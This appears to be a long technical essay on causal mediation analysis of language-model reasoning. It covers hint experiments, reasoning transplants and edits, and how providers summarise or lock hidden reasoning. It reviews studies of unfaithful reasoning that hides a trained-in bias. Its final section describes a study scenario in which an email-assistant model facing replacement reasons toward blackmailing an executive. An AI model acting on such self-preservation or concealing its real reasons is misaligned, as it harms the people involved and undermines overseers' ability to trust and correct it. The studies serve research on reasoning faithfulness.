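Ordinary runs therefore cannot show how often changing the prompt would have changed the outcome of the same run. Chatzi and colleagues point out that this frequency depends on the sampler's exact mechanism. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) assumes the same type of sampler and works backwards from a finished text to noise values that could have produced it.

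Natural effects don't have this problem. E[Y(1, M(0))] depends on how often the model writes each text when the hint is absent and how it answers after each text when the hint is present. It doesn't depend on which M(1) the same noise would have produced alongside each M(0).

### Two related proofs

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, prove that their own kind of network has no mediator-outcome confounding. They take an existing network, such as one that flies a simulated aircraft, and add a layer of vectors that stand for concepts a person would recognise, such as "climb" and "dive". A final component, the head, computes the output from these vectors alone. With input X and internal representation Z, the equations are

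Z = f(X, U_f)

M = g(Z, U_g)

Ŷ = h(M, U_h)

They prove that Ŷ(m) is independent of M given X if the head's noise, U_h, is independent of X and of the other noise terms. This holds because, for fixed m, Ŷ(m) = h(m, U_h) varies only with U_h, while M depends only on X, U_f and U_g.

The proof for language models has the same structure, but the independence it establishes holds only when the question is fixed, which matters in practice. In this network, X does not appear in the equation for Ŷ, so there is no direct effect, and Ŷ(m) is independent of M even when the input varies. For a language model, Y(a, m) = f_Y(a, c, m, U_Y) depends on the question c, which also affects the reasoning.

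Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) make a similar assumption in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, but their aim is to compare language models using records of how people rated their outputs. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and also rate its summaries more highly, so a model's average rating reflects both its quality and its users' tastes. The treatment is the choice of model, the mediator is the text it writes, and the outcome is the rating. U is whatever is unknown about the user.

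The assumption of "no latent mediator confounding", U ⊥ M | X, A, means that once the context X and the chosen model A are known, the user's unrecorded characteristics U give no further information about the text M. This requires X to include every input that affects what the model writes. A small randomised experiment then shows how people rate each text in each context, and rerunning the models on saved contexts shows which texts each model would write. Combining the two, much as the mediation formula does, gives the average rating for each model.

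| | Network with concept vectors | Ratings of model outputs | Hint and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Concept vectors | Text that the model writes for a user | Reasoning |
| Outcome | The network's output | A rating of the text | The model's answer |
| Independence | Ŷ(m) ⊥ M given X | U ⊥ M given X and A | Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′) given C |
| Does the treatment or input also affect the outcome directly? | No | The choice of model does not, but the context can | Yes, both the hint and the question can |
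| What the researcher must hold fixed | Nothing more | Every input that affects the text | The full prompt |

For written reasoning, then, confounding returns whenever C leaves out part of the prompt that varies between runs.

### Easy and hard questions

The confounder most often left out is the question itself. A common way to study reasoning is to collect a model's responses to many questions and check whether responses with correct reasoning are more likely to have correct answers. Suppose that half of the questions are easy and half are hard. The model reasons correctly on 90% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. It answers 95% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones correctly, whether or not its reasoning is correct. With 2,000 questions, the results are as follows.

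| | Questions | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct reasoning | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Easy, incorrect reasoning | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Hard, correct reasoning | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Hard, incorrect reasoning | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| All with correct reasoning | 1,100 | 915 | 83% |
| All with incorrect reasoning | 900 | 335 | 37% |

Answers are right 83% of the time after correct reasoning and 37% after incorrect reasoning. This 46-percentage-point difference comes entirely from question difficulty, because most of the correct reasoning is on easy questions.

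Adding a randomised hint does not solve the problem. Suppose a misleading hint appears with a random half of the questions. It lowers the share of correct reasoning from 90% to 60% on easy questions and from 20% to 10% on hard ones, but never affects the answers. Overall, correct reasoning falls from 55% to 35%, while 62.5% of answers are right with or without the hint. A researcher who ignores difficulty and applies the mediation formula gets 0.832 × 0.35 + 0.372 × 0.65 = 0.533 for E[Y(0, M(1))]. The estimated indirect effect is then 0.533 − 0.625, or about −9 percentage points. Because the total effect is zero, the estimated direct effect is about +9 points, so two false effects cancel, as in the example of diligence and homework.

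The researcher could compare easy questions with easy ones and hard with hard. This works perfectly in the example, but real questions do not fall into two uniform groups, and any difficulty label will miss some of the variation. Holding the question fixed requires no label. The researcher samples many reasoning texts for each question, estimates the effect within that question, and then averages the estimates over questions. Texts for the same prompt differ only because of sampling noise, which is unrelated to difficulty.

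Difficulty may also change how much the reasoning affects the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty. Its experiments alter one reasoning step, remove the later steps and make the model continue from there. Khanzadeh reversed the logic of the first step and found that the answer stayed nearly the same for 96% of science questions but only 20% of mathematics questions. These rates are uncertain because the paper mentions 500 queries in one place and 30 audited reasoning texts in another. If effects vary this much, an average over questions depends heavily on which questions the researcher chose, even without confounding.

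### Instructions and memory that the researcher cannot see

Companies that build products on a language model usually add a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. Suppose a researcher has conversation logs from several products but not their system prompts. If one system prompt tells the model to check its work and also includes reference material, that product will have more careful reasoning and better answers. The answers could be better because of the reference material alone. A hidden system prompt that is the same in every run is not a confounder, although the results may apply only to that prompt.

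In a conversation with several turns, the model's input can include its own hidden reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI says its models before GPT-5.6 did not receive this reasoning by default. GPT-5.6 models do, but the user still cannot read it. Because this earlier reasoning can affect both the reasoning and the answer in the current turn, pooling conversations can produce confounding even if their visible messages are identical.

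The problem is worse if the hint came in an earlier turn, for example if it appears in the user's first message and the researcher studies the reasoning before the third response. The hidden reasoning from the first turn is then a treatment-induced confounder. Unlike the activations at the prompt, it is sampled, so L(0) and L(1) can each take many values. How often a given pair of values would occur together depends on how the sampler works, as in the two-token example. A researcher who can see the hidden text can avoid the problem by treating everything the model wrote after the hint as the mediator. This also requires the user's later messages to stay fixed, because users respond to what the model writes. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their result to single-round use and note that their assumption generally fails when people and models interact over several rounds.

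### Noise shared between reasoning and answer

The proof also assumed that the noise in the answer is independent of the noise in the reasoning. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers. Suppose a researcher generates the reasoning in one run and the answer in another, with the same seed. In the simplest case, the first random number determines both the reasoning and the answer. If it is below 0.5, the reasoning favours option C, and the model answers C regardless of the reasoning. Across many seeds, the reasoning and the answer would always agree, although neither affects the other.

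Using a new seed for the answer prevents this. Rountree and colleagues' proposition likewise requires the noise behind any substituted mediator to be independent of the head's noise. Another solution is to measure the answer's probability, as Zaman and Srivastava did, instead of sampling the answer. The probability involves no noise once the prompt and reasoning are fixed.

Sharing noise between models does not confound the link between reasoning and answer. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses the same noise for Llama 1B and Llama 8B when comparing them, but within each model, the noise for one token is still independent of the noise for the next.

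Chatzi and colleagues number the noise by token position, so Y(1, m) and M(0) can depend on some of the same noise. For example, the 150th token may belong to the answer when the reasoning is short and to the reasoning when it is long. The natural effects are still correct, because when the reasoning ends at the 100th token, the noise for later positions has not yet influenced anything.

### Reasoning shown only as a summary

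Outside researchers usually cannot observe M in the most widely used commercial models. Anthropic at first showed Claude's reasoning "in raw form", but according to its current documentation, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text any more. Users can request a summary written by a different model, which recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 omit by default. OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning and provides summaries only on request. Google describes the summaries for its Gemini models as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". According to xAI's *Model Capabilities*, the company encrypts the reasoning, and users can receive the encrypted text and send it back to continue a conversation.

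Anthropic notes that the model doing the reasoning never receives the summary, so the summary cannot affect the answer and is not a mediator. The summary and the answer are related only through a common cause, the full reasoning. Holding the prompt fixed does not remove this confounding, because the full reasoning still varies from run to run.

In an invented example, a model never chooses option C without a hint. With the hint, 40% of its reasoning texts argue for C, and it answers C after exactly those texts. The hint's whole effect of 40 percentage points is therefore indirect. The summary omits the argument for C in half of these cases.

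A researcher who sees only the summaries finds the argument in those of 20% of hinted runs. Of the other 80%, a quarter still end in C. Since no summary mentions the argument without the hint, the mediation formula gives a direct effect of 25 points and an indirect effect of 15. The true values are 0 and 40. This is the bias that Baron and Kenny expected from a poorly measured mediator. AI companies or regulators who judged a model from its summaries could conclude that most of the hint's influence bypassed the reasoning, when all of it passed through the reasoning in the full text.

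A researcher could try to get around this by moving encrypted reasoning to another prompt without reading it, but providers now restrict this too. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company's interface checks whether reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If they differ, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the reasoning removed instead. The check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since the end of August 2026 on several other models. Starting with version 6.2 of its models, OpenAI removes reasoning if a user has edited the conversation before it. Both companies want to prevent distillation, which means training another model on their models' outputs.

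Anthropic and OpenAI can still run such experiments on their own models, and other researchers can run them on models whose weights are public. For example, a user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* notes that the company's gpt-oss model gives full access to its reasoning.

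## What happens when reasoning is moved from one prompt to another?

Researchers can observe a language model's mixed outcomes, such as Y(1, M(0)), with a transplant. They take reasoning that the model generated under one prompt, place it after a different prompt and let the model continue. Studies have used transplants since at least 2024, but they do not all estimate the same effect.

### Two prompts and two texts

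For a hint, the full procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model the plain question, save its reasoning and record its answer.
2. Do the same for the question with the hint.
3. Place the reasoning from step 1 after the question with the hint and record the answer.
4. Place the reasoning from step 2 after the plain question and record the answer.

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
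|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Y(0, M(0)), from step 1 | Y(0, M(1)), from step 4 |
| Question with the hint | Y(1, M(0)), from step 3 | Y(1, M(1)), from step 2 |

Averaging each cell over many samples and questions gives four probabilities of the hinted answer. The difference between the two cells in a row is an indirect effect, and the difference between those in a column is a direct effect. A researcher who fills only three cells gets one effect of each kind. These two effects add up to the total effect if the missing cell is one of the two transplants, but not if it is Y(1, M(1)).

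The researcher must also decide whether the model may continue reasoning after the transplant. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which moves reasoning between models, compares both options. In "force-answer mode" the model must answer immediately after the transplanted text, while in "free-generation mode" it can add to the text first. Only force-answer mode holds all of the reasoning fixed. In free-generation mode, the model writes the additional reasoning under the new prompt, so the mediator is only the part that the researcher moved. Any effect of the new prompt through the added text is then part of the direct effect.

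### Changed questions

Paul, West and colleagues (2024) used mediation analysis in *Making Reasoning Matter* to study whether models rely on their written reasoning, and were the first to do so, to their knowledge. Their treatment was a change to the question. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became a question about Neptune, who has much more in common with Poseidon. GPT-4 wrote the altered questions, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand.

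They then paired each question with each reasoning text. The indirect effect is the accuracy lost when the original question is paired with the reasoning for the altered one. The direct effect is the accuracy lost when the altered question is paired with the original reasoning. The results below, in percentage points, are for two large models that wrote their own reasoning.

| Task | Model | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
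|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (StrategyQA) | ChatGPT | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| | GPT-4 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | ChatGPT | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-4 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

GPT-4's indirect effect in mathematics was low partly because the model often treated the steps moved from another prompt as mistakes and wrote correct ones. The experiment therefore did not hold the reasoning fixed. GPT-4 may have relied heavily on the steps it wrote itself, so we cannot conclude from the low indirect effect that its answers were independent of its reasoning.

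Paul and colleagues call these effects natural because each model wrote its own reasoning. In a second experiment, they gave twelve models reasoning written by GPT-4 and called the results controlled direct and indirect effects. "Controlled direct effect" is the right term, since the reasoning stays the same while the question changes. Their "controlled indirect effect" is actually a controlled effect of the mediator, which does not measure mediation.

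Both experiments tested ChatGPT, one with its own reasoning and the other with GPT-4's. On StrategyQA, the indirect effect was 15.3 points with its own reasoning and 2.6 with GPT-4's. On causal understanding, it was 21.1 and 4.6. In mathematics, the source made little difference (56.3 and 57.8). Other differences between the experiments may have contributed to these gaps, but a result obtained by giving a model another model's reasoning may not hold when the model is given its own.

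### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

Changing the question creates a positivity problem, because a model asked about Neptune would be very unlikely to write a paragraph about Vulcan. Adding a hint doesn't change the question, so reasoning written for either prompt usually makes sense after the other. Zaman and Srivastava cite Paul and colleagues' study and apply the method to hints. They tested three small models on three sets of questions, then Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen-3-32B on two of them. They used only reasoning texts without hint-related words.

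The balance between the two routes depended on the hint:

| Hint | How the prompt suggests the answer | Which effect was usually larger |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | In a sentence before the question | Neither |
| Metadata | In XML metadata | Direct |
| Black squares | By marking it, as in the solved examples | Indirect |

Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata reveals the answer so plainly that the model can adopt it and then use the reasoning to justify it. The black squares are subtler, so they may influence the answer mainly while the model works through the question. This explanation fits the pattern, but the hints differ greatly in strength. On one set of 2,376 science questions, Gemma 3 4B switched to the hinted answer 2,282 times with the metadata hint and 69 times with the black squares. A hint that acts mainly through the reasoning may have little effect overall.

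The reasoning also affected the options the hint did not suggest. When Zaman and Srivastava measured the combined probability of those options, the indirect effect exceeded the direct effect more often than it did for the hinted option. Part of the hint's influence therefore came from reasoning that weakened the case for the alternatives.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect also differed from zero for Llama 3.3 70B on both sets of questions and for Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA. Qwen could not be tested on the other set because all its reasoning there contained words from the hint. Llama 3 8B often wrote no reasoning after the black-squares hint, which left too few cases to test on two sets.

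Using only reasoning that omits the hint mainly limits which questions the results cover. The models always chose the most probable token, so each prompt had exactly one reasoning text, and selecting texts amounted to selecting questions. The estimates are natural effects for the selected questions. If the models had sampled their reasoning, keeping only some of the texts for a question would have changed the distribution of M(1), and the estimates would no longer be natural effects.

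### What the unhinted baseline leaves out

Zaman and Srivastava measure both the direct and indirect effects against the same baseline, the plain question with its own reasoning, so the two need not add up to the total effect. *MediPFN* (2026), which presents a statistical method for mediation analysis, measures the indirect effect with the treatment in place, and its two effects do add up to the total.

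With the metadata hint, Qwen had a negative indirect effect on both sets of questions, but how to interpret it depends on the choice of baseline. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the reasoning may have worked against the hint. Yet Qwen switched to the hinted answer on 173 of 229 StrategyQA questions. The reasoning may have opposed the hint while the direct effect was stronger. Or it may have made Qwen less certain, which lowered the probability of the hinted answer after the plain question but made Qwen more willing to follow the metadata when it was present. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could keep the metadata in the prompt and compare the answers that follow the two reasoning texts.

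### An influence that builds up over the text

Moving a whole text shows how much it affects the answer, but not which parts of it have that effect. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore moved reasoning in pieces. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice exam questions, with and without a professor's hint towards a wrong answer, and ran each version 100 times. They kept 40 questions for which the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

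Next, they placed the first sentence of this text after the plain question and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on to the end. The hinted answer generally became more common as they moved more of the text. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. An earlier account of the work, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, gives an example in which the first 8 of 30 sentences raise the probability of the hinted answer from 10% to 30%.

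The hint also appears to change how the model reasons. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with the hint. A classifier that used only word frequencies could tell hinted from unhinted reasoning with 65–75% accuracy. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint "nudges" many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step.

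However, the experiment does not measure the size of the hint's indirect effect, because the researchers chose texts that had reached the hinted answer. Suppose a model gives that answer in 10% of runs without the hint and 40% with it, and the whole effect passes through the reasoning. The indirect effect is then 30 points. If a researcher moves only texts from the 40% of runs that gave the hinted answer into the prompt without the hint, that answer may become almost certain, a rise of about 90 points. The effect would then appear three times as large as the hint's total effect.

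The real data show a similar pattern. A replication on a personal website, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, calculated from the original results that the average probability of the hinted answer rose from 30.3% with no transplanted text to 99.3% with all of it. These averages cover the 28 questions left after removing duplicates from the published data.

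The replication also gave the texts to a smaller DeepSeek model, whose rate of hinted answers rose from about 29% to 92.5%. When the smaller model received correct reasoning that the larger model had written without a hint, its rate of correct answers rose almost as much, from 33.4% to 90.7%. Any text that leads to an answer can therefore produce a rising curve, whether or not it was written with a hint. To isolate the hint's contribution at each point, researchers would have to move random samples of both hinted and unhinted reasoning and compare the results.

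### Changing the applicant's nationality

Researchers can also leave the reasoning in place and change the prompt. Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B to decide on loan applications, rewarding it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After training, about 99.5% of its decisions on 2,000 new applications followed this rule, although its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor.

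The model's reasoning changed with the applicant's nationality. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, expenses exceeded income by $1,090. The model called this a minor concern for the Canadian and expected repayment, but for the American it described possible financial strain and a relatively high risk of default.

Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning did not mention nationality. They switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. They interpret this as a sign that most of the effect passes through the reasoning.

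The remaining 15% can be expressed as a natural effect. Let A be 1 for a Canadian applicant and Y be 1 for an approval. An American's reasoning under a Canadian's application gives Y(1, M(0)), and the reverse gives Y(0, M(1)). Because almost every original decision followed the rule, nearly all changes must be toward the decision the rule gives for the new nationality. If the sample contained equal numbers of Canadians and Americans, the two natural direct effects average about 0.15. Each direct effect and its matching indirect effect add up to the total effect of about 0.99, so the two indirect effects average about 0.84.

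This calculation works only because nationality decided almost every application. Suppose a weaker bias changed 10% of decisions, entirely by the direct route. Switching the nationality would then leave 90% of decisions unchanged, even though none of the effect passed through the reasoning. So the share of unchanged decisions is evidence of mediation only when compared with the total effect.

The experiment used one fairly small model, and Arditi and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. In the example, the reasoning also came close to stating the decision before the model gave its recommendation, so keeping the reasoning was almost the same as keeping the decision.

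### Restoring the original reasoning

If a harmful prompt changes the answer by changing the reasoning, substituting reasoning from a harmless prompt should undo some of the damage. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tests this with models that gave up a correct answer about an image under pressure from the user. The experiment kept the image and the pressure but replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure. On mathematical problems, this restored the correct answer in 79.2% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Grok 4.2 recovered almost every time, and GPT-5.4 Mini about half the time. The models recovered far fewer answers on PathVQA, where the errors came more from how they read the image and deferred to the user than from a chain of deductions.

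The experiment compares Y(1, M(1)) with Y(1, M(0)), so it concerns the indirect effect with the pressure in place. It covers only cases where the pressure had worked, so 79.2% is not an average effect over all questions. Some answers might also have recovered by chance on a second attempt. Running the model again with its pressured reasoning would show how many.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a simulated robot. The model, DeepThinkVLA, receives a camera image and a written instruction, writes a short piece of reasoning and then produces the robot's next ten movements. It repeats this cycle until the task ends. The researchers used ten tasks set in the same scene, so only the instruction specified which one to do. They corrupted instructions by changing the names of objects, so that "turn on the stove", for instance, became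 "turn on the cream cheese box".

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success over 600 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Corrupted | Written from the corrupted instruction | 11.5% |
| Corrupted | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction, then edited to name a wrong object | 76.5% |

The first three rows split the total loss of 85.8 points. The corrupted instruction accounts for 38.0 points when the reasoning is correct, and the corrupted reasoning accounts for another 47.8. By this count, about 56% of the loss passes through the reasoning. The fourth row does not complete the crossed table, because completing it would require reasoning written from the corrupted instruction.

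Correct reasoning raised success on all ten tasks, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that it would bring success to within 5–15 points of the normal rate, but the remaining gap was 38.0 points. Some of that gap may come from giving the robot two conflicting texts, and some from side effects of the transplant, which left a duplicate set of markers around the reasoning. They compared the transplant with an ordinary run at only one moment, and the first movement changed slightly. They have not tested whether the procedure alone affects success, which they could do by putting the robot's own reasoning back after its own prompt throughout each task.

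The corrupted instruction can also move the robot to a different position, which then affects both its later reasoning and its chance of success. Position is therefore a treatment-induced confounder, which a single question and answer does not have. Reasoning recorded during a normal run might describe a scene that no longer exists, so Trinh and colleagues generated new reasoning at each cycle instead of replaying the old. They gave the correct instruction to the part of the process that writes the reasoning and the corrupted one to the part that chooses the movements. This makes their results closer to separable effects than to natural effects.

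### Comparing the estimates

Later research has also intervened on the network's internal activations. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces the activations at the positions of the reasoning text and compares the resulting loss of performance with the loss from matched replacements elsewhere. In some cases the difference was close to zero, even though the reasoning looked plausible. But the activations at those positions depend on the prompt as well as the text, so replacing them can also block part of the prompt's direct effect, and the result is therefore not an indirect effect through the written words.

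| Experiment | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues, with the model's own reasoning | Natural direct and indirect effects of changing the question, except where the model rewrote the reasoning |
| Paul and colleagues, with GPT-4's reasoning | A controlled direct effect and a controlled effect of the mediator |
| Zaman and Srivastava | Natural direct and indirect effects from the unhinted baseline, for questions whose reasoning omits the hint |
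| Macar and colleagues | Neither a natural nor a controlled direct effect, but the effect of selected texts, sentence by sentence |
| Arditi and colleagues | Roughly the average of two natural direct effects |
| *Talked Out of the Truth* | The share of wrong answers that recover, which is neither a natural nor a controlled effect |
| Trinh and colleagues | Separable direct and indirect effects |
| *Bypassing the Rationale* | Neither a natural nor a controlled effect of the text, but the effect of activations at its positions |

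Comparing the 85% from the loan experiment, the 79.2% from the image questions and the 56% from the robot does not show which system relies most on its reasoning. The 85% is a share of all decisions, the 79.2% is a share of answers that were already wrong, and the 56% is a share of a total effect, so they could differ even if the systems relied equally on their reasoning.

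## Does edited reasoning act on the answer as the model's own reasoning does?

Many experiments test whether a model relies on its reasoning by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes too. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, for instance, replaced the reasoning with three dots or added a mistake that implied the opposite answer. Such tests rely on consistency, the assumption that the outcome depends on the mediator's value and not on how that value came about. Imai and colleagues express it as a condition on cases where the mediator would be the same with or without the treatment:

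Y(a, M(a)) = Y(a, M(a′)) = Y(a, m) if M(0) = M(1) = m

Mediation analysis requires that a patient who would take two aspirin tablets either way do equally well whether she chose that dose or a researcher assigned it. Whether a model's written reasoning meets this condition depends on what counts as the same reasoning.

### The same tokens give the same computation

If the value is the exact sequence of tokens, consistency holds. A language model has no record of where a token came from, so apart from rounding errors it computes the same result whether the sampler picked the tokens or a researcher pasted them in. A model can detect foreign text only from the text itself, so it would react the same way if it had written those words. However, the researcher has to reproduce every token, including the markers around the reasoning, which the robot experiment duplicated.

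But researchers usually want to learn how the model reasons normally, not just how it responds to one exact text. For example, they change 511 to 611 in a calculation to learn how later steps depend on that number. This requires the pasted 611 to have the same effect as a 611 the model had arrived at by itself. This consistency assumption can fail because the rest of the text still fits 511, and the model may treat the conflict as an error. The experiment then correctly measures the effect of the edited text, but the result is little evidence about ordinary use, where such a text almost never occurs.

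### Text with almost no probability

This is closely related to positivity, which requires every mediator value in the comparison to have a nonzero probability under each treatment. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so in a strict sense almost any text qualifies. Over a long text, however, small differences multiply. If each of 500 tokens is on average 2% less likely with a hint in the prompt than without it, the whole text is about 24,000 times less likely with the hint (0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). Common sampling settings can also make the probability exactly zero. Macar and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

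In medicine, a lack of positivity leaves a gap in the data. With a language model, an experimenter can fill the gap by pasting the text in, and can measure how unlikely the text was by summing the model's log-probabilities for its tokens. This probability affects how to interpret the result, because the mediation formula weights each text by its probability under the reference prompt. A handwritten text that the model would never produce therefore contributes nothing to a natural effect. A transplanted text does have weight in the formula, because the model wrote it under one of the two prompts, but it may still be very unlikely under the other. This probably explains why GPT-4 corrected some of the mathematical steps that Paul and colleagues moved from one question to another.

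### A wrong digit in an easy sum

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, looked for such reactions by having OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers, a task with clear right answers. For 111 + 435, the model wrote "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546" in its reasoning, then stated the sum twice more before the answer. The researchers wrote 256 such texts in one fixed format, changed a number in a single step and recorded what the model wrote next. If the model was using the text, changing the second 511 to 611 should have made it continue with 641.

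Averaged over five steps, the model gave the altered result 39.3% of the time. In most other cases it wrote the original number. The result for the second addition depended heavily on how much of the text the researchers changed, which complicates the simple reading that the model mostly computes the sum internally rather than from the steps it writes.

| Number changed | How often the model wrote the altered result |
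|---|---|
| The first 511 | 9.4% |
| The second 511 | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

Someone who changed only one copy of the running total would conclude that the next step seldom depends on it, but someone who changed both would conclude that it always does. With both copies changed, the model continued from the false statement 111 + 400 = 611 every time, so the disagreement between the copies seems to have mattered more than the arithmetical error. Kang and colleagues think that when the copies disagree, the model usually falls back on the original numbers in the question. Similarly, changing only the last statement of the sum never altered the final answer, but changing the last two altered it 99.2% of the time.

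To test whether the edit itself changes how the model computes, Kang and colleagues made the same change inside the network, which processes each token in a series of layers. When they replaced the activations at the second 511 in one of the layers from 5 to 19, the model mostly gave the altered result. When they replaced them in an earlier or later layer, it mostly gave the original result. They suggest that the early layers detect inconsistencies in the text, so a change made after those layers goes undetected. Changes in the last layers may come too late to affect the result.

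They then tested attention, the mechanism a network uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. They recorded which tokens the model drew on in 20 other additions and made it use the same pattern on the edited texts.

| Attention pattern | How often the model wrote the altered result |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust to the edit | 21.1% |
| Taken from other edited texts | 14.7% |
| Taken from unedited texts | 73.3% |

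The middle row is a control, included because forcing any foreign pattern on a network could disrupt it. Only the pattern from unedited texts made the model use the altered number. This is good evidence that editing a number shifts the model's attention away from it, and therefore that a plain edit underestimates how much the model normally uses it.

The effect was less clear at most other steps. When the model only had to repeat the final sum, forcing either pattern on it produced the altered result less often than leaving attention free did. Kang and colleagues also subtracted from the activations a direction that earlier research had linked to backtracking. This raised the rate for the second addition from 21.1% to 56.6%, while random directions had no meaningful effect. However, the average difference between edited and unedited activations was barely aligned with that direction, and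 they call the result inconclusive.

In another experiment, the model could continue freely after the edit. Two annotators labelled 60 continuations from five addition problems. In 73.3% the model openly corrected the error, and in 3.3% it followed the error to a wrong answer. In 13.3% it carried the error through the steps but then gave the right sum. In 10.0% it added a step that made the calculation correct again, such as turning 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325. A test based only on final answers would count nearly all of these continuations as signs that the model ignores its reasoning, even though an open correction is a response to the altered step.

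The model may be able to add three-digit numbers without written steps, so these rates may not apply to harder problems. A small DeepSeek model followed altered numbers significantly more often, which Kang and colleagues attribute to its training on mathematics.

### Reacting to foreign text without reporting it

A model can react to inserted text without being able to recognize that it was inserted. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) changed half of the reasoning texts of four large open models and asked the models which ones had been altered. Accuracy was at chance without a warning that the texts might have been changed, and usually only a little above chance with one. On two of the three question sets, most models could not reliably tell when the second half of their reasoning was missing. They were also no better at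 spotting changes in their own reasoning than in another model's.

However, models' next-token probabilities do differ between their own text and other models' text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave five chat models one another's responses to the same 20 prompts and measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. This gap was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in a version of Llama that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how unexpected the latest token was. Changing that signal changed the entropy, but the models' explicit reports of inserted text depended on a different mechanism.

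These texts were ordinary responses, not reasoning, but they show why asking a model whether it detected an edit is a poor check on consistency. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found the same separation between recognising inserted text and going along with it. Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference after inserted reasoning that argued against it, without identifying the text as foreign. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models recognised the text as inserted, while a mismatch with their preferences mainly affected whether they went along with it.

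### How models recover

Results on harder problems are similar. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open models on 600 mathematical problems and on others in science and logic. They used seven kinds of edit, including false facts, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a correct step written by another model. After each edit, the model continued the reasoning eight times. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer for nearly every problem.

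This recovery does not show that the models could do without their reasoning, because the researchers kept only problems that every model had already solved, and the models could write new reasoning after the edit. They often began that new reasoning by questioning the inserted text. In unedited reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose after most of the edits, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Even a correct step from another model could prompt doubt. In one problem about placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number, the model responded to such a step with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and explained why before moving on.

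Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model reworded the reasoning so far, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7% and stayed there after the original model took over. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including the false ones, although a manual check of 100 texts found that the meaning was intact. It shortened the reasoning by about 60% in three models but made it several times longer in two others. An edit can therefore change the answer by changing how the model continues reasoning, even when the edit preserves the meaning.

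Doubt also seems to help recovery. Von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each edit to the logic problems. The word raised the share of problems with mostly right answers by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was the opening of an unrelated piece of reasoning, inserted early in the text. For most other edits the gain was 3 points or less.

### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

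If a model reacts unusually to foreign text, then inserting text it could have written at that point should show more accurately how its own reasoning affects the answer. Macar and colleagues call such text on-policy, and they call text the model would not plausibly have written off-policy. They compared the two in a scenario where a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. In some runs, the model's reasoning leads it to blackmail him.

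The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took the rest from other models or from the same model's reasoning in different runs. These sentences changed the rate of blackmail only slightly. The researchers also had the model write many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

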